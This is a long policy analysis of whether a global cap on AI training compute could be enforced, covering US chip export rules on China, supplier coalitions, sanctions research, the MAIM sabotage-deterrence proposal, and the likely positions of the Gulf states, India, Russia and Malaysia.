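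ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power, whereas in April it estimated a third or more. They make up a third of the computing power China can use for frontier training. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so the six months in ChinaTalk's title would require stopping roughly half. The delay to Chinese AI models would probably be shorter because Chinese labs can copy American ones.

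Enforcement is also in doubt. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is highly unusual, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. According to ChinaTalk, a week after the rule's release Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had been the industry's most prominent opponent of controls on China.

The rule has a more basic weakness as a way to bring China into a cap, which is that it sets no terms China could agree to. It is meant to undermine the ability of Chinese companies "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS will decide on licences case by case, but the rule does not say that a Chinese lab could get one by accepting inspections or a limit on its training.

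The treatment of third countries is closer to bargaining. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS will consider how well each government controls exports and cooperates with American investigators. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These five countries can improve their access by changing their behaviour, but the rule gives China no such option.

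### Beijing's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day that "if the US persists, China will take countermeasures", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It also urged Washington to settle the matter through talks. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it breached what the two sides had agreed, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China has made the same objection to such measures since 2023.

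Neither ministry named a countermeasure, but Beijing could retaliate by letting its suspension of rare-earth controls lapse. According to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, the suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls expires on 10 January 2027, and the suspension of restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, expires that November. The data centres' 90 days run out in mid-February, so Beijing could let the first suspension lapse before the rule has had its full effect. The two leaders still met in Shenzhen two days after the threat.

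### Would the suppliers stay together?

The closest thing to a supplier coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to reduce what it called "coercive dependencies". According to VOA, the ten members that signed the San Francisco Declaration promised to work together against smuggling, economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to protect private investment.

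In VOA's account, the signatories did not promise to limit their own AI. They also do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose governments control ASML and TSMC. The group could help catch smugglers, but it would need different members and a different purpose to support a compute cap.

The four main suppliers outside the United States would each risk something different:

- **The Netherlands** restricted sales of advanced DUV machines to China in 2023 under American pressure. ASML still made over a third of its 2024 sales there. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. Beijing blocked exports from its Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and The Hague suspended its order within two months.
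- **Japan** added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls in 2023, though China is a major market for its toolmakers. It also knows the cost of a dispute with Beijing. Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan largely stopped for about two months in 2010, during a confrontation over disputed islands.
- **South Korea** has the most to lose inside China, where Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi. Both companies need American permission to keep those factories supplied with advanced tools.
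- **Taiwan** has the strongest reason to help Washington, on which its defence depends, and in 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own export-control list. But if TSMC stopped advancing, as the MIRI agreement requires, Taiwan could lose some of its importance to its protector.

The damage a defector could do depends on what it sells. Any of the main suppliers can delay Nvidia's production, but Huawei needs to import only the parts it cannot make well. South Korea alone could remove the main constraint on Huawei's output by resuming sales of high-bandwidth memory. If the Netherlands alone sold EUV machines, the effect would be larger but come later.

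So far, suppliers have restricted sales to China in large part because of American law. Washington claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, which include nearly all advanced chips. ChinaTalk cites a report that after the November rule, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to Chinese customers including ByteDance and Baidu. This legal authority makes a coalition easier to assemble but leaves it dependent on one government. If Washington decided to allow chip sales to China, as it did with the H200, its partners would have little reason to refuse to sell their own.

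The partners might also turn against Washington. Forethought argues that countries such as Britain should be willing to side with China if the United States denies them frontier AI, and asks why chip suppliers should then keep serving American companies. Forethought is advising governments, not describing their policies. But if the partners only supply parts while American labs keep the best models, they would have a complaint similar to China's.

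### When do sanctions change policy?

Research on sanctions gives some idea of how likely suppliers are to succeed. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 cases since the First World War and judged 34% at least partly successful. Sanctions aimed at a modest change of policy, such as the release of a prisoner, worked about half the time. Those with larger aims, such as weakening a rival's military or changing its government, worked about 30% of the time or less.

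An earlier edition of this work counted 40 successes in 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape accepted only five of them. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to military force, found that the target had not conceded in eight, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and judged three unclear. Kimberly Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that Pape demanded too much by counting only cases in which sanctions worked alone. The published plans combine economic pressure with other threats, so if one worked, Hufbauer's team would probably call it a success for sanctions and Pape might not.

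Daniel Drezner pointed out that a state that expects sanctions to hurt may give way when it hears the threat, so studies of imposed sanctions miss some of the successes. That favours the coalition plans, but another of his points, from *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), counts against them. He argued that governments use sanctions most readily against rivals but get the smallest concessions from them, because a rival expects further conflicts and fears that giving way now will weaken it later.

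Accepting a compute cap would be a major concession to a rival, so the lower success rates seem more relevant. But none of the studies covers a good like AI chips, which one group of countries controls and whose value changes within months. A cap would also not be a purely one-sided demand if the coalition accepted it too.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is an example of what a successful exchange might look like. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, on the day international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. Both sides knew in advance what Iran had to do and what it would get. China and Russia had supported the UN sanctions, so Iran had few alternatives. China would have many more alternatives, and it also saw the United States abandon the deal in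 2018.

### Washington cannot keep the lead and sell it

Export controls serve two conflicting purposes. They work best at keeping the US ahead of China if they are permanent, but they are useful in bargaining only if Washington is willing to lift them. Most of their supporters are trying to keep the US ahead. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the diffusion rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China". According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the November rule for protecting American leadership in the AI race.

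Timing makes the conflict worse, because China could use any chips it received before a cap took effect to race the United States in AI. Selling chips would be less risky for Washington once inspectors were monitoring them, as Scher and colleagues propose, but the United States would still have to value a mutual limit more than its lead.

Rented computing power might be the easiest thing to trade, because a data center's owner can cut off a customer who cheats. ChinaTalk finds that about 94% of the overseas computing power it can link to Chinese customers is at three sites in Johor. The United States could license those sites on condition that inspectors can check the size of every training run there and that China admits inspectors to a few comparable sites at home. Either side could withdraw quickly if the other cheated, and both would learn whether the inspections worked.

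Beijing would have reason to hesitate, because Chinese companies would be training their best models on chips that Washington could switch off, in buildings where foreigners could observe their work. The offer would be worth most to labs such as Alibaba's and ByteDance's, and least to the officials who want China to stop needing foreign chips.

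## Could threats of sabotage or force bind a state that refuses?

A state that makes its own chips can ignore an export ban, and several plans would then rely on threats of sabotage or force. These threats could probably slow a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence, but they are unlikely to make China comply with a compute cap. The United States and China together could put much more pressure on a third state, at least if it had no nuclear weapons.

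### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

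Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival finishes developing the AI, rather than striking back after an attack as it would under MAD. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The state would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. The rival would have a chance to back down at each step.

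The argument has four premises: states can see a rival's bid in time, they can stop it, the rival believes they would, and the conflict stays limited. If all four hold, nobody has to sign a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say only the minimal forms of MAIM can work without one, and more stable forms would include verification. They see deterrence as a path to an agreement, because they doubt governments will hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason.

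Even if MAIM worked, it would not cap compute. Its clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over the whole job of designing better AI systems. A Chinese lab whose human researchers used far more compute than the MIRI ceiling allows to train a model might never cross that line.

### Could a rival see a bid in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt that threats of sabotage or force would work. First, chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they are an unreliable guide to progress. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from two American administrations. Second, a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Third, the agencies would have many labs to watch. Fourth, spying on a project to monitor it looks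 much like spying to steal it, so each side would have good reason to hide its work.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 2 of 100 large projects are dangerous, and analysts flag 90% of the dangerous ones but also 5% of the harmless ones. They would raise about seven alarms, about five of them false. A government that acted on all of them would mostly attack ordinary data centres.

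Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take only days or weeks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when a threat is justified. A government could base its first threats on what its spies find, but that is when its information would be poorest.

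This premise looks weaker for an American threat against China than for a Chinese threat against the United States, because China may find it easier to observe its rival's labs. Arnold considers security at American labs shockingly lax, while Chinese labs have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. However, China often publishes its models, which helps American analysts somewhat.

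### Where would the line be?

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, progress in AI comes in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would prompt China to act if the United States advanced gradually. The start of fully automated research would also be hard to identify, because AI systems take over a lab's work bit by bit.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter even when its trigger is vague. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. But the victim of a blackout would notice it at once, while two governments could disagree for months about whether a lab had automated its research.

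MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because other states could monitor it more easily. A compute cap has the same advantage. However, governments would then have to threaten force over factories and data centres that mostly do ordinary commercial work, which is harder to justify. As Wildeford and Delaney note, the world regards training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as security officials come to understand superintelligence.

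### Would sabotage stop the project?

Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore consider current projects very vulnerable. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, though China is less exposed because it has a separate manufacturing chain.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. MIRI notes that developers could restore a version of the model saved before the sabotage. It also describes war games in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged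 each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have argued that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. If so, the state might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 points and an attempt has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage. To deter the attempt, failure would have to leave the state at least 11 points worse off than not trying. If the chance of survival were 50%, the figure would be at least 100 points. The less reliable sabotage is, the more harm a state must threaten to do beyond the AI project itself. MIRI warns that this would turn MAIM into a threat of general punishment, with a much higher risk of escalation.

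Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused all talks and kept going. These are reasonable arguments for slowing a race, but a cap has to stop forbidden training altogether. With a ceiling as low as MIRI's, an attacker would also have to find sites with around 1,000 chips, which are much harder to detect than the giant clusters MAIM is meant to target.

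### Between nuclear-armed states

An attack on AI could start a nuclear crisis. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. An American president considering an attack on Chinese data centres would face a similar choice.

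Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that large attacks would be easy to trace and could bring severe retaliation. Small, deniable attacks are easier to carry out without punishment but would probably do less damage. A nuclear response becomes possible at some point between the two, and Mueller expects that neither side would know exactly where.

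In a chapter of the same collection, James Fearon, who used gunslingers to illustrate the commitment problem, says he thinks even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one country destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike. The defender can hide its weapons, move them unpredictably and use decoys, and the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation. He also doubts that AI could provide a perfect missile defence. If he is right, a nuclear power that loses the race would still be very hard to conquer or coerce, so it would have less reason to attack the leader's project and would be better able to resist threats against its own. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could be enough to start an attack.

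*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But labs need good security to keep criminals and foreign spies from stealing their models.

RAND's researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient, without restricting the pace of progress. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas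 MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first. His approach might make war less likely, but it would leave no military threat to enforce a compute cap.

### Does Beijing share the premises?

MAIM is mutual only if Chinese leaders also expect superintelligence to bring dominance. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that China's experts do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They tend to see the competition as gradual and to think that spreading and applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

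Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. That strategy would make espionage a priority and sabotage counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. In either case, they would have little reason to threaten American labs.

China's government would object to American threats against Chinese data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence against a state that seeks total dominance. But China's government called a rule on renting chips "economic coercion", so it is unlikely to accept that an attack on its data centres is self-defence.

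### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that had not yet started operating. The attack closed off one possible route to a bomb, but Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the bombing triggered this programme. It ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors dismantled what remained. Israel had more success in Syria, which apparently never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

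Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. MIRI estimates that these were only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Iran replaced them and had many more by the time it negotiated the nuclear deal.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back one to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment had suggested a few months. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. It also suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could then no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

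These attacks mostly delayed the programs they targeted. A delay of a year or two could be valuable in AI if governments used it to negotiate, but the bombings of Osirak and of Iran's sites also made the remaining work harder to monitor. This is a serious drawback for a compute cap, which depends on inspections.

China also differs from all three targets. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and their programmes depended on a few critical sites. China has around 600 nuclear warheads, its own chip industry and far more places where it could train AI. It could also retaliate economically, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

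China has faced threats of this kind before. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking its nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb. In 1969, during fighting on the border, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack the same facilities. China agreed to border talks that autumn, but it also carried out two more nuclear tests in September. The Soviet threat helped bring China into talks but did not make it give up a technology it considered vital, even when its arsenal was tiny.

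### When China helps to enforce the rules

The MIRI agreement allows force only after diplomacy and sanctions have failed. Members could then disrupt a project with cyber operations before seizing or disabling its hardware. The agreement would require them to limit the scope of any operation and the harm to others. A state that left the agreement would remain a possible target.

This improves on MAIM because the text defines what is forbidden, inspectors provide evidence, and members accept in advance that they could face enforcement. But China could veto any ruling against itself. If Beijing cheated or stayed out, Washington would have to decide alone whether to act, and it would face the same problems as under MAIM.

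The other plans do little to bind a state that refuses. China would also have a veto under Miotti's draft. Kokotajlo's plan would make sabotage more reliable through off-switches and exposed data centres, but China would have to agree to these first.

| Condition | United States against China | United States and China against a third state |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the bid | American intelligence, plus any inspections China accepts | Two intelligence services and most chip sales records |
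| Stopping it | Many sites, and China can make more chips | Usually fewer sites and no domestic source of advanced chips |
| Making the threat believable | The target can retaliate militarily and economically | The target has no superpower to protect it |
| Limiting escalation | Risk of nuclear war | Lower risk, unless the target has nuclear weapons |

MAIM depends on Washington and Beijing being able to deter each other with threats. The MIRI plan depends mainly on the two coercing other countries, which is more realistic, but it first has to bring China in by means other than threats. Scher and colleagues believe a coalition led by both could suppress other countries' projects well enough if it could not persuade those countries to join. This assumes the two would stay united when the target is friendly with one of them.

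It also assumes that the target can be coerced. Fearon argues that even an extraordinary advantage in arms production would give a country little power to coerce North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Russia would be much harder to coerce. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

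## Which way would the Gulf states, India and Russia go?

If the United States and China agreed on a limit, the Gulf states would probably follow, because they depend on both. India might refuse a limit run by two other countries, and Russia would mostly follow China. If the chip suppliers alone agreed on a limit, Chinese labs could turn to the Gulf and Southeast Asia for the computing power that suppliers deny them at home.

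Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow the United States and China once they understand the risks, with security guarantees as one inducement. No swing state (a state other than those two whose choice could decide whether a compute regime works) is known to have taken a position on a compute cap, so the evidence is indirect. In November 2023, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were evidently more willing to warn of a danger than to start a process that might restrict them. They signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. That same week, a UN General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. India and Russia voted against, while Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China abstained.

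### The Gulf

The UAE has the largest plans. Its company G42, controlled by the national security adviser, is building an AI campus with American partners. It should eventually reach 5 gigawatts, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. If each H100-equivalent draws one kilowatt, the first part could run about 200,000 of them and the whole campus five million, nearly three times what China had on its own territory in April 2026. The whole Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centres today, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned, according to figures in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain has said it wants 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Qatar started later, announcing a $20 billion infrastructure venture in December 2025.

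In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE will probably spread the campus over several sites, and that officials are considering air defences, underground halls and caverns inside mountains. G42 says the work is progressing as planned. Such changes would protect the chips from Iranian attacks, but would also make them harder for foreign intelligence to find and for a coalition to disable.

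Nearly all the Gulf's advanced chips come from Nvidia, and Washington decides who may buy them. In July 2026 BIS, the US export-control office, let Emirati government agencies, G42 and G42's cloud company Core42 buy them without a licence, but most other Emirati companies still need one. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their licence-free status. The rule doesn't define what counts as becoming American. Saudi Arabia has weaker access. In 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, but Humain still relies on a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user.

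None of these conditions limits what the buyers may train. But BIS could add such a limit to them when the Emirati firms ask for renewal, which gives Washington a simple way to extend a limit to the Gulf.

The conditions have also reduced the UAE's ties with China. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the UAE agreed to cut AI links with China in return for American technology, and that G42 gave up its investments in Huawei. But the Emirati state funds Mubadala and ADIA still invest in China. Huawei has offered cloud services in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. Park finds no public statement that Washington prefers either country because of its record on China.

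Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, but Saudi Arabia did not. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reports that the signatories plan five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on spreading AI through key sectors. These plans do little to advance a cap. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, also spoke against heavy regulation of AI in 2023, comparing it to the Ottoman ban on the printing press, which he blamed for setting the region back.

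A cap might still hurt the Gulf less than this suggests, because much of its planned business is inference. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the first gigawatt in the UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution there to the most advanced models. The MIRI agreement would still allow this, as long as the models already existed. The Gulf's investments are a bigger problem. Emirati and Qatari funds own shares in Anthropic, and Emirati funds also own shares in OpenAI and xAI. A ban on larger training runs could sharply reduce the value of these shares.

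Inspections would also weaken one of G42's selling points, the "sovereign AI" it offers to governments in the Middle East and Africa. G42 promises them as much legal and political control over their computing as they would have if they owned the equipment. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Andrew Leber, who thinks American ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer. American and Chinese inspectors in the data halls could have the same effect.

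The Emiratis have also shown interest in "digital embassies", servers abroad that remain under the laws of the country that owns them. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. A similar arrangement for AI chips would leave inspectors unsure whose permission they needed, and a treaty would have to settle this before such sites spread.

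Security guarantees are probably the most effective inducement for the Gulf states, especially during a war with Iran. But the UAE has some leverage too. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Microsoft owns shares in G42. An Emirati investment company also bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether that purchase influenced the chip approvals.

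### India

India has fewer chips than the Gulf plans to have, but it would be harder to pressure into joining a treaty. A government programme had made more than 38,000 AI chips available to Indian researchers and companies by late 2025, and Google is investing $15 billion in a data centre in Visakhapatnam. Even if the 38,000 chips averaged half the speed of an H100, together they could reach the MIRI ceiling in about a day and a half.

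Almost all of these chips are American designs. India can generally buy them without a licence because Washington has listed India with its close export-control partners since 2018. India has reason not to take this for granted, since the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped how many it could import.

India joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in February 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration that November. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* says the true test of the declaration is whether it changes partners' access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure. Singapore's experience so far is discouraging, because the day after it signed on 15 November, Washington announced that exporters would need licences to ship it advanced chips.

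India is also in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and the UAE. In 2025 BRICS leaders called for global AI rules under the UN that respect sovereignty and widen developing countries' access to the technology. India's AI guidelines, from the same year, list "innovation over restraint" as a principle. When India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, it made access to computing power one of the main themes. India could still accept a cap, but these positions suggest that it would judge one mainly by its effect on development.

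The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest test of whether other states follow when two superpowers back the same limit. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it together, and it offered members help with civil nuclear power. It needed 43 ratifications to take effect and got them in under two years. About 190 states have since joined, which supports MIRI's expectation, although some important ones took decades.

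India never joined. It objected that the treaty let countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons while everyone else had to give up the option. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, and faced sanctions both times. But in 2008, at the urging of the United States, the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell to India anyway, so it got much of the trade that the treaty reserved for members and kept its weapons.

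India had fewer objections to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for everyone. It was an original member in 1997, declared a stockpile it had previously denied having, and finished destroying it in 2009. The difference suggests that equal rules matter more to India than avoiding foreign inspectors.

The MIRI agreement would set the same ceilings for all its members, but only the United States and China would start on the council that controls it. India fought a war with China in 1962 and lost 20 soldiers in a border clash with it in 2020, so it would find a Chinese veto over the regime especially hard to accept. The council could later admit other powerful states, and offering India an early seat would probably do more to win it over than offering it cheaper computing power.

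### Russia

Russia has few AI chips, though public data is poor. In 2021 its largest internet company, Yandex, listed three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s between them, equal to roughly 1,200 H100s. Together they could reach the MIRI ceiling in about 24 days. Sanctions have since made it much harder for Russia to buy more chips. Russia is under an American arms embargo, so under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), companies with a Russian parent need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate.

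Some chips still reach Russia. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had exported about 1,100 high-end AI servers there. If each held eight chips, the servers would contain nearly 9,000, more than twice Yandex's total. China is the obvious alternative supplier, but Huawei cannot meet demand in China.

Russia has mostly discussed limits on AI as something others might impose on it. In a joint statement in May 2024, which Zonebourse's *Qu'est-ce que le partenariat stratégique "nouvelle ère" de Poutine et Xi ?* summarises, Putin and Xi promised to cooperate on AI and to resist attempts to limit either country's technological potential. Half a year later, Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to work with China on AI research. Russia has also joined WAICO, China's new AI organisation. An American-led cap would be the kind of limit the 2024 statement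 opposes, but Moscow would find it much harder to denounce a cap that China had helped to found.

Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and does not mention AI. The three countries agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, which could later take up AI. But Russia's standing in that dialogue comes from its nuclear warheads, and Russia has no comparable position in chips.

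Sanctions relief would be the most valuable thing Washington could offer Russia. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that American officials have suggested reopening trade if Russia ends the fighting in Ukraine. Russia would have to give up little AI, so a cap might be easy to add to a wider settlement, but the AI deal would then depend on the war. Yeni Şafak's *Xi and Putin meet in Shenzhen a day before Trump trilateral* (2026) reports that the day before he met Trump and Xi, Putin told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that sanctions had failed, though he would have reason to say so if he hoped to have them lifted.

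### The hosts in Southeast Asia

Malaysia hosts much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and 55 of its 117 approved projects were operating by November 2026. The chips that matter most are American, as they are in Indonesia and Thailand, and Malaysia's trade minister told operators to obey the new American rule on remote access two days after its release. He has not proposed any limit on AI itself. The government plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, but the bill will probably not reach parliament until 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the disclosure rule will cover only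 chips under American export controls, so operators would not have to report Huawei chips. The ministry has no details yet about operators' Chinese customers. Malaysia would probably stay in a compute regime if investment and chips kept coming, but it might leave if Chinese companies could offer both.

### If Washington and Beijing agree but a Gulf state refuses

Suppose the United States and China sign the MIRI agreement in 2028 and the UAE stays out, with 1 gigawatt of data centres already running. That is enough power for a million H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each. Together, these chips could pass the agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes and complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month. An export ban would not stop either run, because the chips would already be in the UAE.

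But the UAE could not easily use all the chips. American companies are helping to build and run the first gigawatt, and the agreement would require them to stop. If the government could keep only a tenth of the chips working, the larger run would take nearly ten months. Nearly nine in ten people in the UAE are foreigners, so the government would also depend on engineers whose home countries might punish them for doing forbidden research.

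The coalition could apply pressure faster than that. Washington protects the UAE from Iran, and China is one of the UAE's largest trading partners. If both backed the limit, the UAE would have no comparable protector to turn to. Rather than stay out, it would more likely threaten to do so in order to win the right to keep running existing models in its data centres, and perhaps compensation. The expectation that other countries would follow the United States and China looks strong here, provided Washington is willing to press a country that has invested so much in American AI.

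Every licence-free shipment before a deal gives a possible holdout more chips, so the exports that now tie the Gulf states to Washington could make them more dangerous if they later refuse to join.

India and Russia matter most in this scenario. If India refused to join on grounds of fairness, it could give other developing countries a respectable reason to stay out, as its criticism of the NPT did. India also trains many engineers and would be hard to isolate. Russia could shelter researchers and investors whose work was illegal elsewhere, protected by its nuclear weapons. But Russia would still need chips, which China would have promised not to supply, so restraining Russia would fall mainly to Beijing. If the parties relied on the UN Security Council for enforcement, as Miotti's draft does, Russia could also veto it.

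### If only the suppliers agree

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan limit their own training and withhold chips from China, which refuses to join. The Gulf states, India and the Southeast Asian hosts still receive chips. American labs need less computing power abroad for training, so some data centres there have spare capacity, and Chinese labs would be the obvious tenants.

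The size of a leak matters much more here than in the first scenario, because China already has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory.

| H100-equivalents that escape control | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Addition to China's domestic stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.06% |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 3% |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 28% |

A thousand hidden chips could breach a global limit but would hardly help China in a race. A host would need hundreds of thousands to make a real difference to China, so the suppliers could ignore small leaks and concentrate on a few large sites, which are much easier to find.

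Renting out 500,000 H100-equivalents at an assumed $2 an hour each would earn about $9 billion a year. That is under 2% of the UAE's economy, a poor return for risking its chip supply and American protection. Malaysia has an economy of similar size but less at stake in its relations with Washington. The incentive is stronger for individual operators, which would receive the rental income while their country bore most of the consequences.

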